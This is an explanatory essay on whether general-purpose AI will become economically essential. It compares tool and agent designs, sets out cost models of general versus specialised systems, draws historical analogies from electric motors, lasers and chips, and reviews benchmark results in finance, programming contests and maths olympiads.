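# Will general AI become economically essential, and how does market pressure shape what gets built?

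## What would it mean for general AI to be economically essential?

Developers sell artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad forms. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many tasks. The models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, draft letters, translate, explain contracts and write computer code. A specialised system, or narrow AI, does one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, for example, only plays the board game Go.

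Businesses used narrow AI systems for decades before general ones existed. Whether they will come to need general AI depends partly on costs and partly on market pressure, which is the influence of customers, rivals and investors on what developers build and how fast. The answer also matters to researchers who study the dangers of AI, because some of them have hoped that the world could get most of the benefit from systems that act less freely than the ones they fear. Much of their writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people.

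### Breadth and autonomy

Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do well. It is separate from how freely the system acts, though people who argue about "general AI" often confuse the two.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a May 2012 critique, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He described two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives to it. The agent executes A. Today's language models do not usually score a list of actions explicitly, so looser definitions are more useful now. A tool gives information or does one bounded step and leaves decisions to a person, while an agent carries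 out a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each step.

Four products fill the four possible combinations.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **One job** | Google Maps, planning a route | A high-frequency trading program |
| **Many jobs** | ChatGPT, answering questions in a chat | Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants |

Karnofsky's own example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore the suggestion. A high-frequency trading program is just as narrow, but it buys and sells within fractions of a second. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that no profitable trading firm could afford to have many people checking its decisions. ChatGPT is broad, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it for a wider range of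 tasks over time. In an ordinary chat, it only returns text, and the user decides how to use that text.

Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are both broad and autonomous. *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a dot as an assistant that has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working when nobody is watching. In the article's example, a user preparing a product launch has left work for the day when a rival releases a competing product. The user phones the dot, and by morning it has reworked the positioning and launch materials for the user's product.

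So the trading program has far more freedom than a ChatGPT conversation but does far fewer jobs. The same software can also either act as an agent or only present information. Karnofsky noted that IBM's question-answering system Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but could equally well just display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

### The model, the product and the buyer

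"General" and "specialised" can describe a model, the product a company builds on it, or the firm that buys the product, and the labels need not match. When OpenAI introduced dots, it also announced "specialist dots" for accounting, marketing and legal work, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) by the Chinese technology publication 赛博禅心. An accounts department that buys the accounting version is buying a specialised product from a company whose main business is general models.

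Electronics followed the same pattern much earlier, with general components built into specialized products. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) quotes a textbook on the flip-flop, a standard circuit element that can replace the gears in a clock and that engineers also use, unchanged, in computers and tape units.

A company can also build a broad product from narrow models by routing each request to whichever model suits it best in quality or price. The customer sees one assistant that handles everything.

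Buyers also differ. A law firm does one kind of business but may want a general assistant for its many small clerical jobs, while a supermarket group does dozens of kinds of work and may buy a separate narrow system for each. A sales figure for "specialised AI" is therefore weak evidence about the technology underlying the products, and a reader has to check whether the figure describes the products or that technology.

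### How developers make and price these systems

A general-purpose model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, often along with images and other data. For text, the model learns to predict the next token, a unit of about a word or less. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. The developer can do all this without choosing in advance what the model will be used for.

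Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small amount of data, such as a bank's past replies to customers, to suit it to a particular use. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model, and passes on some of the stronger model's skill at a lower running cost. Anyone can run or adapt an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its parameters. Many specialised systems now begin as general models, so "specialised" often describes a system's final form rather than its origin.

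Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, usually charged per token. It varies widely even within one company's range. 赛博禅心 reports that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to the intelligence of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, while the fastest version of Astra produces 300 tokens a second at six times the standard price. A buyer who does not need a frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, can save a lot by using a less capable one.

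Small differences in token prices matter because the volumes are so large. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that other companies' software uses. That is roughly 32 trillion tokens a day, so a price difference of one dollar per million tokens would amount to about $32 million a day.

### Three senses of "essential"

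When someone says that the economy will need general AI, the claim may concern a product, a firm or the economy as a whole.

General AI is essential to a product if the product would fail without it. The everyday test is to replace the general model with the best specialised substitute and see whether customers would still pay. They would stop paying for an assistant that answers questions on any subject, but they would still pay for a route planner. Translation is a less clear case. Specialised translation programs had millions of users before general models could translate well, so the answer depends on the quality customers have since come to expect.

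General AI would be essential to a firm if the firm would lose to its rivals by going without it while they kept it. Firms might still lose little if they all gave it up together. A trading firm with slow software loses trades to faster rivals, but if every firm slowed down equally, much the same shares might change hands a moment later.

General AI is essential to an economy if output would be much lower without it, even after everyone had time to find substitutes. There is no agreed threshold for "much lower". It could mean a permanent loss of one per cent of national output or of a third, so anyone who calls the technology essential in this sense should say how large a loss they mean.

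These tests all compare general AI with the next best alternative, and the history of factory power shows why that comparison matters. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced economists to the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing. Many industries use it, it keeps improving, and its improvements make it more worthwhile for those industries to innovate themselves. In their account, the steam engine supplied factories with a generic function, continuous rotary motion. Electric motors then took over that function, growing from less than 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century to over 80% by 1930.

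Factories still needed rotary motion after they replaced the steam engines that had supplied it. An economy might likewise come to depend on automated translation, programming and bookkeeping without depending on any single broad system that does all three. AI as a whole could be a general-purpose technology even if every AI system were narrow.

The same history shows that need can grow with use. Steam power reached machines through belts and shafts, which forced factory owners to group the machines close to the engine. Small electric motors let them put each machine where the flow of work required it, and a good part of the productivity gain came from that rearrangement. A factory rebuilt around electric motors would have been far worse off after losing them overnight than a factory that had never had them. Evidence about the harm from a sudden outage therefore does not settle how much would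 be lost if the technology had never been available, or the reverse.

Plenty of useful technology passes none of the tests. If an office worker who saves ten minutes a day by drafting emails with a chatbot lost access to it, the emails would still go out, the employer would keep its customers, and national output would barely move. Even a very popular product fails the tests if most of its uses are like this one. Google reports that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use its Gemini Enterprise product. That figure doesn't show whether they need the product to compete or could drop it next month with little harm to their business.

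### From tool AI to GPT-3

The debate over whether advanced AI must be broad and autonomous goes back at least to a phone call on 10 May 2011, in which Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains a paraphrased transcript of the call and the emails that followed. Karnofsky proposed an AGI that would work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, the system would report a plan, and the user would adjust it or walk away. Tallinn doubted that such a system would stay that way. He suggested that adding a loop to carry out the system's own recommendations would be trivial, and that groups with competing systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time those systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but thought it mattered little.

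In his May 2012 critique, Karnofsky argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because practically all software already worked that way. He was proposing a system that could do a very wide range of tasks with very little autonomy. Gwern disagreed, arguing that customers and competition would favour agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services that could together cover nearly any task, including developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the reviewer noted that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems and saw no reason for anyone to write one program that did both jobs. Drexler thought a service limited to one task could still have broad knowledge. For example,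 a translation system might draw on psychology, history and chemistry but do nothing except translate.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. Users could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the same model would translate, summarise or answer questions, often passably and sometimes well. This breadth was a by-product of pretraining, though the reviewer had seen no reason to build it in 2019. GPT-3 took no actions of its own, so it was roughly the kind of broad tool Karnofsky had imagined, though much weaker. Even so, Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate an agent after learning only to predict text.

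### The market in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading general-purpose models, and they compete closely. Anthropic released two strong models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, a few days before OpenAI's September event, which 爱范儿 described as a counter-attack.

OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. In the summer it announced that it had passed one billion active users and two million businesses. CTV News reported that OpenAI had expected to reach this milestone sooner, before competition from its rivals increased. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September. Google counted 950 million monthly users of its Gemini app in the second quarter. The last two figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

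Models from these companies now also work as agents. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI counted more than two million weekly users of Codex, its agent for writing software, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million. A gap was expected because Codex is made for programmers, but it still shows how much of the demand was then for a broad tool. The September launch extended agents well beyond programming. OpenAI opened dots the same day to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, who can now ask a model for an answer or leave it to do the whole job.

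## When is one general system cheaper than many specialised ones?

A company that wants AI to do many jobs can train one general-purpose model and adapt it to each job, or build a separate specialised system for each. The general model is very expensive to train and usually costs more to run than a specialised system, but with specialised systems the company has to pay to develop each one. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many jobs there are, how much they have in common and how heavily people use each system.

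### The basic comparison

Suppose there are N tasks, and users send Q requests in total over the working life of the systems. Training the general model costs F, adapting it to each task costs a, and running it costs g per request. A specialised system costs S to develop and s per request to run. The two totals are:

- one general model: F + N·a + Q·g
- separate specialised systems: N·S + Q·s

Rearranging these shows that the general model is cheaper when

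F + Q·(g − s) < N·(S − a).

The left side is the cost of generality, which is one large training bill plus the extra running cost. The right side is the saving on development, which grows with each added task. The comparison assumes that both approaches do each job equally well, which we can check only by testing them on particular jobs.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used this kind of calculation to update Drexler's picture of a growing collection of AI services. Barnett thought that training a new model from scratch for each task would be extremely wasteful once a good model took around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Many readers of Drexler's 2019 report had imagined developers doing this, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power, so that automation would spread gradually through the economy. That was reasonable when training budgets were tiny, as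 they were when Drexler was writing, just before the release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

Barnett's example uses invented figures. Automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Creating "general intelligence" costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Leaving running costs aside, the totals are:

| Tasks | One general model | Separate specialised systems |
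|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $1.009 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $1.099 trillion | $100 trillion |

A general model also changes when tasks get automated. If each task needed its own system, companies would automate the most profitable task first and then wait until another was worth a trillion dollars. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until someone had spent the $999 billion, but after that any task worth more than $1 billion would be worth automating.

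This result depends heavily on the price of a specialised system, which Barnett set almost as high as that of general intelligence. The general model therefore breaks even at the first task. If a specialised system cost $20 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the general model would need 53 tasks to be cheaper.

Either assumption can be realistic, depending on the task. A program that plays Go needs no knowledge of history or tax law, so its developer can leave out nearly everything a frontier model learns. Answering a customer's complaint requires vocabulary, common sense and some knowledge of whatever the customer mentions. A specialised system that did this well would have to learn much of what a general model learns, at much of the same cost. A general model therefore saves the most money when its tasks require much of the same expensive training.

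The company making the choice also rarely pays all of F. It buys access to a model someone else trained, at a price that includes a small share of the training cost. If a model cost $2 billion to train and two million businesses split that cost equally (both figures are invented), each would pay $1,000. A firm with a single task may then find the general model cheaper, even though training one itself would never have been worthwhile.

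### What raises the cost of each route

The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the case for specialisation in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He observed that it was often easier to make two systems that each did one task well than one system that did both. At the time, for example, it was easier to build a program that played a single Atari game quite well than one that played them all. He also saw this pattern in biology and economics, where cells tend to become more specialised in larger organisms, as workers do in more complex economies.

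Specialisation among workers is a limited guide to AI. People specialise partly because training takes years and nobody can practise two trades at once, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes and have one copy translate while another writes code. Developers still have a reason to build specialised models, because a larger model needs more computation for every answer.

Garfinkel later suggested several forces that instead favour generality, including a shortage of data. A developer with a trillion Shakespearean sonnets could probably train a sonnet-writing system on those alone. Because Shakespeare wrote far fewer, the developer does better to train on a wide range of English first and then fine-tune on the sonnets. In the cost comparison, scarce data raises S, and sometimes no amount of money will buy a good system trained only on its own task. Garfinkel noted that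 this is a reason to make training general, but that the system people finally use could still be narrow.

A general system can also be cheaper when a firm does not know what it will want from AI next month. The firm may prefer to pay for breadth now rather than build or find a new system for each task. A user can give a language model a new task just by describing it, whereas using specialised services requires a programmer to find the right one and learn how to connect to it.

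Developers face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, since they must pay F before they know how many tasks the model will serve. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, studied this problem in the history of computing. In Bresnahan's model, an inventor expects some value from an invention on its own and a share of any further value from combining it with someone else's. The inventor multiplies that share by k, the estimated chance that a useful partner invention exists and can be found. Before anything is on sale, k is often low, because knowledge of what each industry needs is scattered among firms that don't know of one another. Bresnahan argues that inventors automating white-collar work have therefore rarely been able to plan a general technology around its future uses. More often, they sold something specific, and other people learned from it what else was possible.

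Coordination also costs money. Three people cooking a meal together have to agree who does what and keep track of one another's progress, and Garfinkel expected separate AI systems to have similar trouble. Ten specialised systems form 45 possible pairs, and each pair that exchanges work needs a shared format and a way to catch misunderstandings. The basic comparison leaves this cost out, so it makes specialised systems look cheaper than they are whenever a job passes through many of them.

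A supporter of Drexler could answer that AI will become good at building and coordinating new specialised systems, which would lower both S and the cost of coordination. Garfinkel was unsure whether this would be enough in the long run.

### How large are the natural bundles of tasks?

The economist Robin Hanson discussed bundling in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single advance seldom brings a large part of all progress. Drexler had made a similar argument about tasks. A group of tasks forms a lump if splitting it among separate services would be much less efficient than giving it all to one.

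Hanson compared AI services with firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a monopolist in each industry, and then a few giants that ran everything. Most scholars today do not expect unregulated firms to grow that large. Research on whether firms "make or buy" what they need suggests why. A firm gains by doing a job itself if the job needs close coordination with its main business or a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought that people worried about AI were repeating an old mistake by imagining a "glorious new shiny unified thing" with little internal structure.

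Hanson quoted several critics who expected larger lumps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in vision and language, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems assembled from separately designed parts. Shah expected a single system to overtake a collection of services in the same way, once somebody could build it. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar faculties, combining them would be more efficient, which is the argument for paying F once. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems of the day had a lot of structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need more.

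Barnett replied to Hanson that a foundation model is the kind of lump Hanson had thought unlikely, a single investment that would account for most of the cost of automating nearly every task and that only a few firms could afford. Barnett still expected the finished products to vary in breadth, because general models cost more to run. A system doing a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible whatever the expense, while a translation system could work with far less computation.

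Since 2020 the industry has looked more like Barnett's account of training than Hanson's. A handful of companies train the leading models, and many products use them. Drexler, who had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, also came to think that general ability makes specialisation easier. But general ability has arrived in stages rather than all at once. GPT-3 could do some useful work, its successors could do more, and customers paid for each.

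Barnett accepted that generality increases by degrees. He estimated that going from a model that could barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. The low figure would mean a rapid change, while the high one would allow a long series of partial steps that could give Hanson's small firms plenty of work.

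### Small models made from large ones

The cheapest arrangement often combines a general model with small specialised ones. A company can use the general model for most tasks and distil a small model from it for a task that comes up very often. Because the small model learns from the general one, its developer does not pay S again.

Let d be the extra cost of making and testing the small model, and let q be the number of requests for that one task. If the small model does the job well enough, distillation pays when

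d < q·(g − s).

Suppose distillation costs $200,000, the general model costs $10 per thousand requests, and the small model costs $1 per thousand. The small model then saves $9 per thousand requests, so a company recovers the $200,000 after about 22 million requests. A bank that answers 5 million routine questions a month would reach that point in about four and a half months. A small law firm that sends 2,000 requests a month would need more than 900 years.

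The same total demand can therefore favour either kind of system, depending on how that demand is spread across markets. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, distinguish broad demand, spread evenly over many markets, from deep demand, concentrated in a few. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in general purpose technologies as a firm long-term strategy*, illustrate the difference with 100 buyers in ten markets. Demand is broad if each market has ten buyers, and deep if one market has 91 and the other nine have one each.

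If each of those buyers sends a million requests, the invented prices above give these results:

| | Broad demand | Deep demand |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in each market | 10 million | 91 million in one, 1 million in each of the others |
| Cheapest arrangement | General model in all ten markets | Small model in the largest market, general model in the other nine |
| Cost of distillation and running | $1,000,000 | $381,000 |

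No market in the broad case reaches the 22 million requests needed for distillation to pay for itself, but the large market in the deep case has more than four times that many.

### Evidence from the laser industry

Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, looked for this effect among 204 American laser firms between 1993 and 2001. Lasers suit the test because some types serve more markets than others. An alexandrite laser, for example, works for both dermatology and industrial drilling, while a krypton fluoride laser works for drilling but not dermatology. The researchers scored each type by the share of all laser applications it could serve, and counted a firm as investing in generality when the average score of its products rose from one year to the next.

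A laser firm can sell its lasers to other manufacturers or build them into finished equipment that it sells itself. The theory predicts that a firm selling components gains more from generality, because it can reach extra markets without paying for a factory and a sales force in each. The drawback is that a general laser fits any one market less well than a laser designed for it. Firms that already make finished equipment have less reason to sell components, because they can reuse their factories and sales staff when they enter a related market.

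Six states, beginning with New York in 1994, introduced safety rules that raised the cost of making finished laser equipment but had little effect on makers of the lasers themselves. Conti and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, comparing firms in those states with firms elsewhere before and after the rules came in. The number of firms selling finished equipment fell by about 15% in the affected states. Firms became more likely to invest in general lasers and sell them as components if they had no equipment business of their own, or if their potential buyers were spread evenly across markets. Across all firms, however, the increase in this likelihood was only about 3% and statistically weak.

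In their other laser study, Conti and colleagues followed 82 firms that sold only lasers at the start of the period. They found that each extra year of age raised a firm's chance of investing in generality and remaining a component supplier by almost four percentage points. The effect was larger where demand was broad. Selling general components was therefore more than a stopgap for young companies that had not yet found their market.

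Both studies support the link between broad demand and general technology, but they measure what suppliers chose to make and do not compare the costs of the alternatives. Lasers are also physical goods, and adapting one to a new market takes engineering work that adapting a language model often does not. Because adaptation costs less, generality should be more attractive for AI than it was for lasers.

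### How use improves a general technology

The calculations so far treat F and g as fixed, but in the theory of general-purpose technologies they change as more people use the technology. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a supplier sells a general technology to many industries. Each improvement encourages research in those industries, which leads to new products. These raise demand for the general technology and give the supplier a reason to improve it again. More industries find it worth adopting as its quality rises and its price falls.

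Unrelated industries benefit from sharing a supplier of general models. A hospital's spending on a general model helps pay for improvements that a shipping company will also use, which would not happen if the hospital bought a system built only for hospitals.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also showed why a market would develop such a technology "too little, too late". The supplier has to charge more than the cost of production to earn back its research spending, but the higher price gives its customers less reason to innovate. No single price fully rewards both sides for their work. Each industry would also like the others to spend more on the technology, but has no reason to consider the others' benefit when it sets its own budget. So the market may not produce the cheapest arrangement for the whole economy, even when everyone would gain from it.

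Large early buyers can help start the process. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point to the American military, whose demand for advanced components supported microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, and to the Bell telephone system and IBM.

Falling prices can also make wasteful methods worthwhile. Digital logic often takes far more steps than a mechanical part to do the same job, but it replaced mechanical parts because mass production made it so cheap. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by about 1992. Using a frontier model to sort invoices is similarly wasteful, but a business may reasonably do it if the price is low enough.

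### When computers were general and chips became specialised

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip to run a calculator. Intel instead designed a universal processor that could run a calculator or anything else, depending on its software. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe how that decision led to decades in which processor sales funded improvements that increased sales further.

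Household electric motors, unlike computer processors, became more specialised. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several household appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Yet homes today contain many different motors, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference to the rate of improvement. Powerful motors stayed expensive, so no single design could suit both the fan and the blender. Universal processors improved so quickly that they would soon catch up with a specialised chip a customer had bought.

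Their model makes this exact. A specialised chip starts out faster but costs more, so for the same money the buyer could have a series of universal chips, each better than the last. Let T be the number of years that series would last, λ the yearly improvement in universal chips, and r the natural logarithm of 1 + λ. The specialised chip is the better purchase if its initial speed advantage is greater than

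(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT),

which is the average performance of the universal chips over those years, compared with the first of them.

How fast a specialised chip must be to break even depends on how many the maker can sell. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a specialised chip costs $30 million to design and $50 apiece to make. A universal chip costs $100, including its share of the fixed costs, and lasts four years. If the maker sells 167,000 specialised chips, each one's share of the design cost is about $180, which brings its total cost to $230. The same money would buy enough universal chips to last a little over nine years. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over that time is about ten times the starting level, so a specialised chip must be ten times as fast as the first universal chip to break even.

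American processors improved by about 48% a year for the money between 2000 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The slowdown greatly reduced the number of chips a maker had to sell:

| Initial speed advantage | Break-even at 48% improvement a year | Break-even at 8% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
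| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The lowest figures are too optimistic. With sales of only 27,000, each specialised chip would cost about $1,160, and the buyer would have to use it for 46 years to match the cost of the universal ones, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. If use is limited to eight years, the minimum from the same equations is 200,000 sales at either rate of improvement. The speed advantage needed still falls from seven times to 1.4 times, so the slowdown favours specialised chips even with this more realistic limit.

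Google's experience fits the model. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double the capacity of its data centres. Instead, it designed a chip that could run only neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Google estimated that the gain equalled seven years of ordinary progress in processors. Specialised chips like this one later made it affordable to train and run general-purpose models.

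Thompson and Spanuth warned that each customer who left universal chips for specialised ones would make others more likely to follow. The makers of universal chips lose sales and have less money for research, so their chips improve more slowly and specialised chips become more attractive. Users whose work is too rare or too varied for a specialised chip are left with a technology that hardly improves.

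### Why a fast-improving model is hard to undercut

The same reasoning applies to a company that distils a small model. If the general model keeps getting cheaper, the company saves less on each request and has less time to recover its costs.

In the invented example, a company that sends a million requests a month would recover its $200,000 in about 22 months if prices stayed the same. Suppose instead that the general model's running cost falls steadily by half each year, while the small model's stays at $1 per thousand requests. The general model becomes just as cheap after about three years and four months. By then the company has saved only about $116,000, so it never recovers the $200,000. Even if the small model's running cost also halved every year, the total saving would stay below $156,000.

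Falling prices for general models would barely affect a company with five million requests a month. It would break even on a specialised model in a little over five months, compared with about four and a half at constant prices. Rapid progress in general models therefore removes the case for specialised models in tasks of moderate volume but barely weakens it for the very largest tasks. If progress slowed, many medium-sized tasks would become worth a small model of their own.

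Customers' expectations can shorten the time further. If they come to expect answers as good as the newest general model's, the company may have to replace a small model that still works well. If it had to do so every year, it would need about 1.9 million requests a month to justify the cost, even if prices stayed constant.

### Where the chip analogy fails

Specialised and universal chips are separate products, and the owner of one gains nothing when the other improves. But when a better general model is released, a company that uses a small model distilled from the old one can pay d again to distil the new one and pass on part of the improvement. Barnett expected most important AI systems to descend from a few base models in this way, and noted that they could inherit faults as well as skills.

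Breadth also affects the performance of chips and AI models differently. Space on a chip is limited, so the large, fast memory that varied work requires leaves less room for doing many calculations at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare a universal processor that can do 28 calculations in parallel with a graphics chip that can do 3,584. A language model, by contrast, can gain from learning about other subjects. For instance, translation systems do better on languages with few written examples when developers also train them on other languages. A slow universal chip eventually produces the same result as a fast specialised one, but two AI models can give different answers to the same question, so a fair comparison of the models' costs has to include the cost of mistakes.

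Moving between chips can also be very expensive, because programmers may have to rewrite their software. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 a line, or about $500 million for the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office. That expense discourages customers from leaving universal chips and from returning once they have left. By contrast, a company that replaces its small model with a general one mostly has to redirect its requests, adjust its instructions and test the results, so it can try specialisation without committing itself for long.

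The effect on funding is harder to predict. A chip customer that leaves takes all its money elsewhere. A company that distils a small model through the developer's service still pays the developer, which can put some of the money towards the next general model. A company that starts from an open-weight model may pay that model's developer nothing. If most high-volume work moved to models built from open weights, the remaining customers would have to cover more of F, and higher prices would encourage more of them to leave. The companies that had left would eventually suffer too, because there would be no better general model to distil their next small one from.

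## Do general models beat specialised ones at particular jobs?

The cost comparison assumed that general and specialised systems do a job equally well. Researchers have tested this by giving both the same tasks, and the result depends a good deal on how developers built the specialised system. Some train a model from scratch on one field, while others fine-tune an existing general-purpose model. Developers may also add hand-made procedures, such as rules for choosing among a model's answers. A win for a fine-tuned model is weaker evidence against generality than a win for a model trained from scratch, because much of the fine-tuned model's ability comes from general training.

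### Financial text

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on a mixture of financial and ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out the same month, had no special preparation for finance. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared their own test results for GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores and the scores of small models that each did only one task.

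| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts about a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 47 | – | 56 |
| Answering single questions that need calculation | 78 | – | 69 |
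| Answering such questions in a conversation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

The last two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses something or raises a false alarm.

GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on every task they shared except finding names, despite the large investment in building BloombergGPT for finance. Li and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's greater size was part of the reason, so the result does not show that breadth alone made the difference.

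The small models did much better against GPT-4. Most were fine-tuned versions of general language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The name-finder was an older statistical program trained from scratch on similar agreements. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when its training examples came from a general collection instead. A small specialist can fail on material only slightly different from what it was trained on.

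### Programming contests

OpenAI's experiments with programming contests give a closer comparison, because the specialist and the general model came from the same line of research. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students solve six problems worth 100 points each and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised model that OpenAI entered in the 2024 IOI under contest conditions. OpenAI made it by giving o1, a general model that works through a problem at length before answering, more reinforcement learning on programming. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

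The developers then added a hand-made procedure:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points.
2. Generate 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
3. Run the candidates on test inputs that the model has also written.
4. Group together the candidates that produce identical outputs, and rank the groups.
5. Submit the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average.

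A few months later OpenAI tried o3, a newer general model, on the same problems. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. It scored 396, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On the contest website Codeforces, o1 was rated 1,673, the full o1-ioi system 2,214 and o3 2,724. In training, o3 had developed its own way of checking a fast program, by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their answers.

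o3 also had far more training than o1, and OpenAI did not report what would happen if o3 used the old procedure. So the experiment shows a new general model overtaking an older specialist, but it can't show that hand-made procedures had stopped being useful.

Later work at the chipmaker Nvidia suggests that specialised methods are still very useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took a general open-weight model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by generating, grouping and ranking many candidate programs. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned Nvidia's own general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on contest solutions. Their system submits ten varied programs, shows the model the scores and has it try again,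 for five rounds. They ran it during the 2026 contest, under the students' time and submission limits but with up to 760 graphics chips. It scored 535 points, compared with 498 for the best student.

That is the strongest result for a specialist in this field, but much of it depends on a general model. GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model from China, wrote the solutions used to fine-tune Nemotron. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, Nemotron earned 45.5% of the points before fine-tuning and 59.4% afterwards, while GLM-5.2 earned 66.0%. The live test did not include GLM-5.2 with the same five-round procedure, and GLM-5.2 might have done even better.

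### The Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 with a version of its general model than it had in 2024 with specialist systems. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of the general model, read the problems in English and scored 35, enough for a gold medal, within the students' time limit.

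The 2025 system was partly specialised, however. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI reached gold the same summer with a model it had not built for the Olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both systems were better than the models most people could use. The models in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems, all scored below 40% on the same Olympiad.

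That gap closed within a year. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that AI systems achieved perfect scores in 2026, as did only seven of 666 students. Cheap general models did well too. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding software maker Cline, describes a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, for a total of 12 cents.

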